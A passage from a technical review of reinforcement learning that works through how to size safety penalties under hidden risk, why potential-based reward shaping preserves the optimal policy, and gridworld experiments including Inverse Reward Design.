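The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps before the agent starts to receive −K. A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever, so it is worth at least r_min at every step, or r_min / (1 − γ) in total. The lemma follows from requiring the unsafe action's total to be lower than the safe action's and solving for K.

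With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, a safe action is worth at least −100 and an unsafe one at most −90.4K, so the per-step penalty K must exceed 1.106. Losing 1.106 at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of about 111, which nearly matches the 112 from *Safe Value Functions*. The small gap comes from counting one step differently. The bound is easy to compute but requires knowing H, the most steps failure can take. If failure can take 50 steps, K must exceed 1.65, so a designer who assumed 10 has no guarantee that the penalty is large enough.

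The agent also has to predict which actions are unsafe. Thomas and colleagues do this with a model that returns a set of possible next states, always including the true one, and they calculate values as if the worst of these would happen. If some action is still worth at least r_min / (1 − γ), the action with the highest value is safe. They note that in unfamiliar states the set is probably so large that no action meets this condition. In experiments with four simulated robots, they averaged over several learned models instead, because assuming the worst case worked less well and probably discouraged exploration. Their algorithm had far fewer safety violations than several other methods, with comparable task performance.

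*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same comparison to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It keeps the estimated values of both unsafe and unfamiliar actions below a threshold. An agent trained this way may avoid harmless actions that are unfamiliar.

### The Minmax penalty

When actions have random effects, guaranteeing safety may be impossible. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) study tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, and they consider only policies that are certain to end the task. They call a policy safe if it makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible from every state.

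Their *Minmax penalty* depends on two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps that any such policy takes to finish, from any state. The *controllability* C measures how much the choice of policy matters. For each pair of policies, find the starting state where their chances of a safe ending differ most. C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below the smaller of

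R_min and (R_min − R_max) × D / C,

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step.

Two policies can differ in task reward by at most about D × (R_max − R_min), while their risks differ by at least C. The penalty is large enough that the smallest difference in risk outweighs the largest difference in reward.

With step rewards between −1 and 0 and D = 20, the penalty is −40 at C = 0.5 and −400 at C = 0.05. An agent with the larger penalty would give up up to 20 points of task reward to reduce its risk by 5 percentage points. If the real harm is 40, that reduction is worth 2 points.

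Taken literally, the definition gives C = 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, so the formula has no finite value. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this in their example by ignoring policy differences that have no effect on what happens.

That example is a chain of four states: a start, a trap, a middle and a goal. Every step costs 1. From the start, action a₁ leads to the middle with probability 1 − p and to the trap with probability p, and action a₂ swaps these probabilities. From the middle, each step reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise stays in the middle. If p = 0, reaching the goal costs 2 and a₂ leads straight to the trap. The best policy is then to enter the trap if its penalty is 1 and to go to the goal if the penalty is above 2.

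For other values of p, comparing the expected costs of the two actions shows that the agent chooses the less risky one when the trap penalty exceeds 1 + 1/(1 − p).

| p | Diameter D | Controllability C | Minmax penalty | Penalty actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 11 |

A penalty equal to D alone is too small in every row with randomness, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found it the worst choice in this chain. The Minmax penalty is always large enough, but at p = 0.4 it is almost four times as large as necessary. This contradicts the second half of their 2023 theorem, that any weaker penalty makes the best policy unsafe. Even with the least favourable step rewards between −1 and 0, a penalty of 4.7 is enough at p = 0.4.

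The 2024 version of *ROSARL* makes a weaker claim. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that works regardless of the task rewards, and uses D and C only to bound it from above and below. It also proves that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard.

The practical algorithm avoids the estimate by tracking the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated for any state and using the difference as the penalty. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as a method that works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

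The 2023 paper tested the rule in a gridworld where the agent must go round a wall to reach a goal while avoiding a square of lava. One move in four was random. With fixed lava penalties between 0 and 5, agents with small penalties kept ending up in the lava, and agents with large ones took longer to learn. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. As the share of random moves rose from 0 to a half, the learned penalty grew and the agent took longer, safer routes. Its failure rate still rose, because it started next to the lava.

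They also tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where a robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards. They compared it with a standard learner (TRPO) and two methods that limit the total cost (TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO), with the limit set to zero. The three comparison methods kept relatively high failure rates. The learned penalty reduced failures sharply but also lowered returns. In a simpler task with one large obstacle, random moves hardly affected the failure rate. The robot could sense the hazards in all of these tasks, so the results do not show how the rule performs when hazards are hidden.

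### When every action carries some hidden risk

The tiger problem always has one safe door, so an agent that could see through the doors would meet the conditions of *Safe Value Functions*, and a larger penalty would do it no harm. An agent that has heard nothing faces a 50% risk at either door. If it can only open a door or walk away, opening is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × P on average, so it walks away whenever P is above 10, even if the real harm is only 5 and opening a door would be worthwhile.

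More generally, an action that gains G and meets a hidden hazard with probability q is worth G − qP. If q is zero for some action, the penalty drops out of that action's value, which is why larger penalties were harmless. If q is above zero for every action, raising P means that ever smaller differences in risk can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent must choose between an action that gains 10 with a risk of 2% and another that gains 1 with a risk of 1.9%. If the real harm is 40, the actions are worth 9.2 and 0.24. Once P exceeds 9,000, the agent chooses the second and loses about 9 points each time to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

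This extension to hidden hazards is an inference from the averaging argument, and none of these proofs covers it. Massiani and colleagues come closest. They expect, but do not prove, that failure penalties harm optimality when random disturbances mean the agent can never be sure of avoiding failure, and they suggest limiting the risk instead. Their case is relevant because a hidden hazard affects the agent's choices in the same way as a random one until the agent gets evidence about it.

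Lemma 3.1 fails for the same reason, since it ranks safe actions above unsafe ones and so assumes that a safe action exists. Work on *safety filters*, programs that replace an unsafe action before the agent carries it out, makes the same assumption. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that training with a perfect filter does not reduce the best performance a safe agent can reach, even when outcomes are random. They assume that some states are safe, that every training run starts in one of them, and that a perfect filter exists, which is impossible if the filter cannot detect the hazard.

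The Minmax theorem does not require a safe action to exist, because it defines a "safe" policy as the least risky one available. A penalty above the Minmax threshold makes that policy the best one, however valuable the task is. If the designer lets the agent end a run by giving up, which carries no risk, then by the theorem the agent's best policy under such a penalty is to give up immediately.

Hidden hazards can also inflate the learned version of the penalty, because the agent may raise it after accidents it could not have avoided. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that when outcomes are random, each accident lowers the agent's value estimates and so raises the penalty. In an idealised case without discounting, the best state is worth 10, and in the worst state the agent can only take a step that hits a hazard with probability q. If the penalty is P, the worst state is worth −qP. The rule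 sets P to the difference between the two values, so P = 10 + qP, which gives P = 10 / (1 − q). The penalty settles at 20 when q is 0.5 and at 100 when q is 0.9, and it grows without limit when the hit is certain.

### Guarantees that allow some risk

Many algorithms keep the agent exploring by giving it a bonus equal to the entropy of its policy (a measure of randomness) multiplied by a *temperature* α. An agent trained this way takes every action with some probability, including unsafe ones, so no finite penalty rules out failure. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker guarantee. They call a policy *δ-safe* if, in every safe state, it takes each unsafe action with probability at most δ. For any δ above zero, a large enough penalty makes the best policy δ-safe and arbitrarily close to the best policy that never takes unsafe actions.

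The size of this penalty depends on the temperature α. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions that are equal except that one incurs an immediate penalty P. The optimal policy takes the unsafe action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(P/α)). To reduce this probability to 1%, P must be 4.6 at α = 1 and 46 at α = 10, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3α to P. In a cliff gridworld, Massiani and von Rohr's group found that a high enough temperature outweighed any fixed penalty.

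Even when the chance of an unsafe action is limited at each step, it can be high over a whole run. An agent with a 1% chance of taking an unsafe action at each of 100 steps will take at least one in 63% of runs. The 2025 paper removes the randomness after training by always taking the most likely action, and proves that this is safe once δ is small enough. The proof assumes predictable dynamics and a visible state. It also assumes that safe actions exist, so it does not help an agent whose every action carries a hidden risk.

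The same paper shows that an agent can learn to stay still even when nothing is hidden from it. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy positions, some agents trained at high temperatures learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. An agent that acts partly at random may slip because of its own actions, so it keeps well away from states where a slip would be dangerous.

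A *chance constraint* limits the probability of failure directly. It works even if every action is risky, as long as some policy stays within the limit. In the two-route example, the direct route has a 10% risk of a hit and the detour has a 5% risk. If the designer allows hits on at most 7% of trips, the best policy takes the direct route 40% of the time and the detour 60%. No penalty reliably produces this behaviour, because the agent switches completely from the direct route to the detour at P = 120. At exactly 120, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, including always taking the direct route, which breaks the limit.

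Massiani and colleagues (2021) make the same point with a smaller example. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or take an action that earns 1 and always leads to failure. They use a discount factor of 0.1 and allow a discounted risk of 0.01, so the agent should take the failing action one time in ten. Only a penalty of 10 is compatible with that behaviour, but it makes both actions worth zero, so a trained agent could always fail, never fail, or do anything in between. A Lagrange multiplier can replace the fixed penalty, though it can make training unstable.

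With a chance constraint, someone still has to supply the probabilities of hidden hazards. Many methods also limit the average cost over many runs, and Oh and colleagues point out that this still permits rare catastrophic failures in individual runs.

### An upper limit from the risk a designer accepts

A designer who wants an agent to act despite some hidden risk needs an upper limit on the penalty. Let G be the reward the agent gains by acting, compared with its best alternative that avoids the hazard. If the hazard is present with probability h, acting is worthwhile when G exceeds hP, so the agent acts whenever h is below G/P. To let it act at hazard probabilities up to q, the designer should set

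P = G / q.

When the risk is exactly q, the agent is indifferent, so P should be slightly lower. For a gain of 10 and an accepted risk of 1%, the penalty is 1,000. Raising it to 10,000 would make the agent refuse at any risk above 0.1%. If the alternative is also risky, q is the difference between the two risks, which gives the fork's threshold of 120.

If the penalty arrives k steps after the gain, the agent discounts it, and the formula becomes P = G / (q × γ^k). In an example from Massiani and colleagues, the gain is 1, failure is certain and the delay is one step with γ = 0.1, which gives their penalty of 10. The probability q must also cover the whole action. For example, a corridor of 50 steps with a 0.1% risk at each step has a total risk of about 5%.

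The rule can be combined with a lower bound. Suppose a robot's possible gains range from 5 to 20. If it knows that a hazard is present, it should not act even for a gain of 20, so the penalty P must be above 20. If the probability of a hazard is 1%, it should act even for a gain of 5, so P can be at most 500. Any penalty above 20 and up to 500 meets both conditions. But if the designer wants the robot to act for a gain of 5 even when the probability is 50%, P can be at most 10, which conflicts with the lower bound. The designer then has to give the robot better information or use different penalties for different tasks.

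Within such a range, the natural choice is a penalty equal to the real harm, because the agent then weighs the hazard as the designer would. The table shows an action that gains 10, where a hit does real harm of 500. The last two columns give the true value of the agent's behaviour.

| Penalty P | Agent acts when the risk is below | Worth at 0.5% risk | Worth at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 7.5 | −15 |
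| 500 | 2% | 7.5 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Penalties of 500 and 10,000 both stop the agent from acting at a 5% risk, but the larger one also stops it at 0.5%, where acting would be worth 7.5. A penalty of 100 is too small and lets the agent act when it should refuse. When the designer knows the harm only roughly, the choice of penalty depends on which risks the agent is likely to meet and which mistake is worse.

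The formula can also be used to check the accepted risk, q. A designer who accepts a 1% risk for a gain of 10 has implicitly valued the harm at 1,000. If a hit could kill someone, that figure is far too low, and the designer should lower q before setting the penalty P.

When a hazard is visible, q is 1, so an immediate penalty just above G is enough to prevent hits, and a larger one does not change the best policy. When a hazard is hidden, a penalty large enough to rule out every hit also rules out any action with a risk above zero. Such a penalty makes sense if the harm is severe enough to justify giving up the task, or if the agent can check for the hazard first. Otherwise, a larger penalty gives the agent no new information to act on. In Hao's experiments with hidden pillars, a larger collision penalty did not solve the problem.

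## Proofs about which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged

An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may take a very long time to find it, so designers often add rewards for partial progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. These rewards can teach unintended behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for getting closer but not penalising it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*.

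Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns 1 for each metre of progress towards the goal. Riding in a circle 5 metres across then earns about 5 per lap, and with little discounting the laps soon add up to more than the goal is worth. Riding in circles is the best policy for that reward, so more training would not fix this.

### The sum that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward that cannot cause this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to each step from s to s′ the reward

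F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. What remains is

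γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The second term is fixed before the agent acts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the best policy stays the best. Starting the sum at any later state s lowers the value of every action there by Φ(s), which does not change their ranking.

With this reward and no discounting, the bicycle earns 5 on the near half of its circle and loses 5 on the far half. With discounting, a lap earns exactly as much as standing still for the same number of steps.

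Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a shaping reward must be potential-based to preserve the best policy, unless the designer makes assumptions about the environment or its rewards.

### Ends of runs and changing potentials

When a run does end, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) depends on where the agent stopped, which the agent can influence. Suppose a robot can step either to the printer, for a reward of 10, or to a doormat, for no reward, and either step ends the run. If the doormat has a potential of 20 and γ is 0.9, stopping there earns an extra 18, so the robot will prefer the doormat. Grześ (2017) removed the problem by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero.

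Hazards often end runs, so this condition matters for penalties. If falling down the stairs ends a robot's run and the stairs keep a potential of −10, the designer has added an ordinary penalty of 9 for falling. That may be sensible, but the theorem no longer applies. Müller and Kudenko point out that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts a run short.

A potential may change during training, for instance because the designer learns more about the environment. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the best policy still doesn't change, provided that when the agent leaves a state, the program subtracts the same potential it used on arrival. Suppose a robot enters a cell with a potential of −10 and receives a reward of −9, and the designer raises the potential to −4 while the robot is inside. If the program uses the new potential when the robot leaves, the reward for leaving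 is 4 and the visit sums to −9 + 0.9 × 4 = −5.4, a net penalty. Using the old potential makes the reward 10, so the visit sums to zero.

### A potential of −10 on a suspect cell

Suppose a designer thinks that one cell of a grid may be dangerous, gives it a potential of −10, and leaves every other cell at zero. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are:

- entering the cell: 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9
- staying for a step: 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = +1
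- leaving: 0 + 10 = +10

The discounted shaping rewards from a visit sum to zero, however long the visit lasts. A robot that walks straight through gets −9 and then, one step later, +10, which is worth 9 after discounting. If it stays for one step first, the total is −9 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 0, and if it stays forever, the total is −9 + 9 = 0.

To compare this with a plain penalty of 9 for entering the suspect cell, suppose the goal is worth 50. The direct route takes four steps and enters the cell on the second, while a detour takes six steps and avoids it.

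| Extra reward | One visit sums to | Direct route | Detour | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5 | 29.5 | Direct |
| Potential of −10 | 0 | 36.5 | 29.5 | Direct |
| Penalty of 9 on entry | −9 | 28.4 | 29.5 | Detour |

The second and third designs give the same reward for stepping into the cell. The potential differs only in its rewards for staying and leaving, which a designer may find absurd in a place the robot should avoid. Deleting those rewards would turn the potential into the plain penalty.

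Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for a learner such as Q-learning, adding shaping rewards from a fixed potential has the same effect as adding the potential to the learner's starting estimates. A potential of −10 on a cell therefore lowers the learner's initial estimate of that cell's value by 10. This can steer early exploration away from the cell, but experience gradually overwrites the lower estimate.

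Potential-based shaping therefore cannot add a prohibition. If entering the cell does harm that the task reward leaves out, an agent trained with the potential will eventually walk through it whenever that is shorter. A designer who wants a lasting detour has to change the best policy on purpose by using a reward augmentation, as Hao did with the penalty for coming near hidden pillars.

Shaping cannot correct an oversized penalty either. At the fork with two routes, a penalty of 250 made the direct route worth −9, the detour −2.5 and standing still 0. If a designer tries to get the robot to move by giving the fork a potential of −10 and the end of every run a potential of zero, each value rises by 10, to 1, 7.5 and 10. The robot still does best to stand still until time runs out.

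Shaping also does not make the choice between two close routes easier to learn from complete trips. It shifts the total for every trip from the fork by the same constant, so the gap between the routes and the spread of their totals stay the same. A robot that compares whole trips at a penalty of 100 still needs about 5,500 trips on each route.

Shaping can remove a loop that a badly designed bonus creates. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each cell it adds to its map, but the map can hold only a limited number of cells. When the robot looks into a side room, it adds six cells, and when it turns away, the map drops them, so it can earn the same six again. With γ = 0.9, turning back and forth forever gives a discounted return of about 31.6, more than an immediate goal reward of 30.

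The designer can instead use the number of cells on the map as the potential. With 20 other cells on the map, looking into the room gives 0.9 × 26 − 20 = 3.4, and turning away gives −8. Together they give −3.8 after discounting, the same as standing still for two steps, so turning back and forth no longer gains anything. The robot also no longer has a lasting reason to explore for its own sake, and will look into the room only if that helps with the task.

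### Potentials on states the agent cannot see

A simulator can compute a potential from the part of the state it hides from the policy. The potentials of all states after the first cancel along every run, whatever the agent observes, so the theorem also covers policies that act only on observations. The first state's potential remains and can make returns vary from run to run, but no policy can influence it.

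The shaping rewards become noisier for the learner when the potential depends on something the agent cannot see. Suppose the suspect cell contains a hazard in one run out of ten, and its potential is −10 in those runs and zero in the others. In runs with the hazard, the shaping reward is −9 for entering the cell and 10 for leaving it. In the other runs, both are zero. The agent sees the same cell each time, so the rewards look random to it, and a learner that updates its estimates one step at a time must average them out. The reward for leaving has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so it takes 900 visits to estimate the mean to within a standard error of 0.1. If the potential depended only on the visible cell, one visit would be enough, because the reward would not vary between runs.

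As with a hidden penalty, only the average matters, so the hidden potential adds noise but guides the agent no more than a steady potential of −1 on the cell would. A designer can avoid the noise by using that average directly, or by training a separate value estimator that receives the hidden state and can subtract the potential exactly.

### Potentials on beliefs

The average changes as the agent gathers evidence. Eck and colleagues (2016) therefore extended the theorem to POMDPs by defining the potential as a function of the agent's belief b, so the shaping reward is F = γΦ(b′) − Φ(b).

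The simplest such potential is the expected potential of the hidden state, which here is −10 times the probability of a hazard. In the example with noisy readings at the fork, the robot starts with a probability of 0.1, which an alarm raises to 0.31 and an all-clear lowers to 0.03. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is −1.77 for an alarm and 0.76 for an all-clear. The alarm comes 26% of the time, so the average shaping reward for a reading is 0.1, the same as for waiting a step without one. On average, then, this kind of potential does not reward the robot for information. A designer could choose a potential that rises with certainty and rewards information early, but later shaping rewards would cancel that gain by the end of the run.

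*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses an expected potential for tasks with several stages, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to an office. A *reward machine*, a diagram of stages joined by arrows, tracks the agent's progress. Noisy sensors report events such as "at the coffee machine", so the agent holds a belief over the stages. The potential of a stage is the number of stages minus the number of arrows to success. In the paper's worked example, the agent is first certain of a stage with potential 3, then gives even chances to another stage with potential 3 and to success, which has potential 4. The expected potential rises from 3 to 3.5, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15.

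On the coffee task, agents learned faster with this shaping than without it and ended with similar performance. However, the proof for runs that end does not cover this formula, because success and failure both end the run and the formula gives success a potential of 4 and failure a very large negative one. The failure term acts as an extra penalty, which could make an agent that cannot rule out failure more cautious than the task reward alone would.

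The same paper includes an example of a belief that becomes wrong. One detection at the coffee machine gives the agent a belief of 0.65 that it has coffee. The agent then pushes against a wall and stays where it is, and the program counts the same detection again as new evidence. After two such steps the belief is 0.96.

With a potential of 10 for having coffee, the first of these wasted steps would receive a shaping reward of 1.39, compared with −0.65 if the belief had not changed. This could slow learning. But the potentials still cancel in the sum, because the program adds and subtracts the same number whether or not it is accurate. Computing the potential from a wrong belief therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the potential is zero at the end of the run.

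A wrong belief does more damage when it enters the task reward. Parac and colleagues also compute the reward for finishing the task from the belief, as the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure. An agent could in principle earn this reward by staying in a spot where a sensor keeps giving the same false reading. They report that repeated readings had little effect in their experiments.

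They did, however, see noise build up in the agent's belief that the task was over. Their program ends a run once this belief reaches 0.5, so when every sensor was noisy, small false probabilities could add up and end the run too early. In this test, agents with a correct, hand-written reward machine did worse than agents with a learned machine in which the false probability built up more slowly. Shaping could not have prevented these early endings, because the agent's belief determined when the run stopped.

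### Turning a bonus into a potential

Many useful bonuses are not potential-based. Novelty bonuses, for example, depend on everything the agent has done so far. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, convert such a bonus into potential-based form by adding it to the reward as usual and subtracting the whole amount in the last step of the run.

Suppose a run has four steps, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent earns bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.33 in the first three steps. Their discounted sum is 1.72. Rewards in the last step are discounted by 0.9³, so the program subtracts 1.72 / 0.9³ = 2.36 there, which brings the discounted total of the bonuses and the subtraction to zero.

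This preserves the best policy because, at any moment, all the future bonuses cancel with the part of the final repayment that covers them. Only the repayment of bonuses already collected remains, and the agent's next action cannot change that. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on later actions, which excludes a few bonuses, such as those for reaching states from which the agent will have many options.

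Forbes and colleagues tested the method in an 8-by-8 gridworld where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. The agent sees only part of the grid, and its network has memory. It receives a bonus of α/n for its nth visit to a position. The program counts visits using the true position, which the agent does not receive directly. Unmodified, this bonus rewards delay. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one more step lowers the value of the goal reward by at most 0.005, while a second visit to a cell adds 0.0125. The agent gains by waiting until it has visited the cell about four times.

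They also tried paying each bonus back after one or ten steps instead of at the end, and subtracting the average bonus from each payment so that early steps would not look better than late ones. The table gives the results at these settings. Runs lasted at most 640 steps.

| Bonus | Training steps to converge (millions) | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain | 6.07 | 62.0 |
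| Paid back at the end | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| Paid back at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Paid back after 10 steps | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| Paid back after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| Paid back after 1 step | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| Paid back after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 | 37.5 |

Agents with the plain bonus learned the task but took about 25 steps too many, as the calculation of delay would suggest. Most of the converted bonuses removed much of this waste and also sped up learning. The proof does not guarantee that an agent will learn, however. The bonus in the third row leaves the best policy unchanged, yet the agent never found a good one. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the large repayment at first teaches the agent that the end of a run is bad. Learning was also fragile in the version with repayment after one step and no average subtracted, which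 converged here but failed at α = 0.02. Forbes and colleagues report variation across 16 parallel copies of the environment, not across repeated training runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed converting arbitrary advice into a potential over pairs of states and actions, learned while the agent trains. They claimed that the best policy would not change if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in the proof. The shaping rewards leave a term that depends on the action the agent is about to take, and starting the potential at zero removes that term only for the first action. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative uses the advice to steer the agent's choices early in training, then reduces its influence to zero, so bad advice eventually has no effect. A designer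 would repeat the mistake in the 2015 proof by attaching a warning to an action, such as opening a particular door, and expecting the ordinary theorem to apply.

### How large a potential should be

The size of a potential does not affect the best policy, but it affects how quickly an agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko use the true value of each state as the potential, which should give the best guidance. The best action in every state then earns exactly zero, and every other action earns less. In a 25-by-25 gridworld, agents with this potential reached the goal quickly when their starting estimates were 0 or 0.01, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when the estimates started at −1 or 1. If the estimates are too low, the first action the agent tries looks good even if it is wrong, and if they are too high, the agent has to try everything.

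They show that if reaching the goal is worth 1, other steps are worth 0 and the agent's value estimates start at zero, every non-terminal potential should lie between 0 and 1. If the potential of the state before the goal is above 1, the total reward for stepping into the goal is negative, because the agent loses more potential than it gains in task reward. If a state's potential is below 0, the agent gets a positive reward for ending the run from there without reaching the goal. They note that the incentive to finish at the goal must come from the task reward, since shaping cannot create it.

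Shaping can also penalise slow progress. With a positive potential and γ = 0.99, a step from a potential of 0.5 has to raise it by more than about 0.005 to earn a positive shaping reward, and a smaller improvement loses reward. If the potential grows exponentially with progress, the agent needs to make the same amount of progress from every state to avoid this loss.

A designer can also add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state to offset the starting estimates and the ordinary step reward. If every step has a reward of −1, γ is 0.95 and the estimates start at zero, the constant is −20. The shaped reward for ordinary steps is then near zero, which matches the starting estimates. But the potential is zero when the run stops, so the last step has a reward of almost 20 whatever state the agent is in, even if the run stops because time ran out.

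In Müller and Kudenko's gridworld, some agents with the right constant converged very quickly, while others got stuck returning to a cell where an earlier run had timed out. The best policy was still to go to the goal, but the stuck agents did not find it in 250,000 steps. Agents did not get stuck this way in two standard control tasks with neural networks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley. The car task has a penalty of 1 per step, and the constant that cancels this penalty gave the best results.

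### Potentials from vision-language models

Writing a good potential by hand takes knowledge of the task. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a vision-language model to create one. The model compares pairs of camera images and picks the one that looks closer to a goal described in words. A second network learns a score from these choices, and the method maps the score to a range from 0 to 0.9, below the goal reward of 1.

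They used small models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, whose choices were often wrong. On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, while always picking the same image would give 49.5%. The larger model picked the second image in at least 80% of comparisons on its four tasks, whichever order the images came in.

Agents nevertheless learned faster with the resulting potential than with the goal reward alone, though the gain was slight on the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance. An existing method, RL-VLM-F, adds the learned score directly to the reward. It did about as well as the potential on two of the five main tasks but interfered with learning on the other three, because its errors became part of what the agent was optimising. On a button-pressing task, agents with the potential also learned faster than agents with a hand-designed dense reward.

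To isolate the effect of wrong labels, they replaced the model with a program that gave correct labels a fixed share of the time. Learning improved clearly once 60% of the labels were right. When every label was wrong, the potential steered agents away from the goal, but they still learned the task through the learning algorithm's random exploration. This depended on them reaching the goal by chance often enough for the true reward to outweigh the misleading guidance. On a task where chance success is rarer, an agent could go the wrong way throughout training, even with the same guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

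## Experiments in gridworlds

In a gridworld, researchers can compute the best policy exactly. When a trained agent takes a detour, they can compare its route with that policy to tell whether the reward makes the detour worthwhile or the agent has learned badly. They also choose where to place every hazard, so an experiment can isolate one cause. These experiments can show that a mechanism produces a behaviour, but not how often the behaviour occurs in robots with real cameras and motors.

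### Terrain that never appeared in training

In the lava gridworld of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the agent met lava while it was learning and could find out that lava was bad. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent trains without lava. A designer called Alice expects her robot to meet dirt, grass and a target in a gridworld called Lavaland, and the training map contains only these. She writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. In the test maps, 5% of the cells are lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight through it.

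The proposed remedy is to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells. If w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote and w is a candidate for the weights she really meant, the probability of w is proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot considers Alice's reward, and φ̃ is the list of average feature counts when the robot follows w̃ in the training map. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. A candidate w therefore becomes more likely if Alice's reward leads to behaviour that scores higher under w than the behaviour the alternatives lead to.

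Suppose Alice could write either "avoid grass", which makes the robot walk 10 steps on dirt, or "ignore grass", which makes it walk 6 steps, 3 of them on grass. She writes "avoid grass". One candidate reward function has a weight of −2 for each grass cell and another has −0.5, and both have −1 for each step. With β = 1, Alice would have written "avoid grass" with probability 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.08 under the second. If the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, the robot should now be 92% sure that the weight is −2.

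Neither route contains lava, so adding a lava weight to either candidate does not change this calculation. The robot's belief about lava therefore stays the same, however much it learns about grass.

A robot that averages over the candidates ignores this uncertainty, because it makes the same plan as it would with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw several sets of weights from the distribution and plan for the worst one. If the lava weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, its average is 0, but the lowest of ten samples is −0.82 on average. With a lava weight of −0.82 and a penalty of 0.1 per extra step, the robot will take up to eight extra steps to avoid one lava cell.

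The experiments use four versions of Lavaland. In two of them, the robot has a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. One of these two tests whether the robot drives into the lava. The other gives it two sensors whose readings always match in training but differ on lava, which one sensor registers as grass and the other as the target.

The remaining two versions have no lava feature. The robot receives 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. In one version, the designer collects 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target and fits a reward directly to the numbers. Because the examples cover only three terrains, many sets of 50 weights fit them equally well but assign different rewards to lava. In the other version, the designer first builds a classifier that labels every cell as dirt, grass or target, so the robot receives one of these three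 labels even for lava.

Robots that inferred the true reward and planned for the worst case touched lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that followed the written reward, even without a lava feature. The classifier version was much harder for every method because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The worst-case planner also needs a reference point, and whether the robot moves can depend on which one the designer chooses. Suppose going forward is better than staying by 5 under one candidate reward and worse by 1 under another. If the designer fixes the value of staying at zero under both rewards, going forward has a worst case of −1, so the robot stays. If the designer instead fixes the value of going forward at zero, staying has a worst case of −5, so the robot goes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that fixing the value of the starting state makes a robot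 stay put when the reward is very uncertain. In their tests, using the average features from the training map as the reference worked better, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map.

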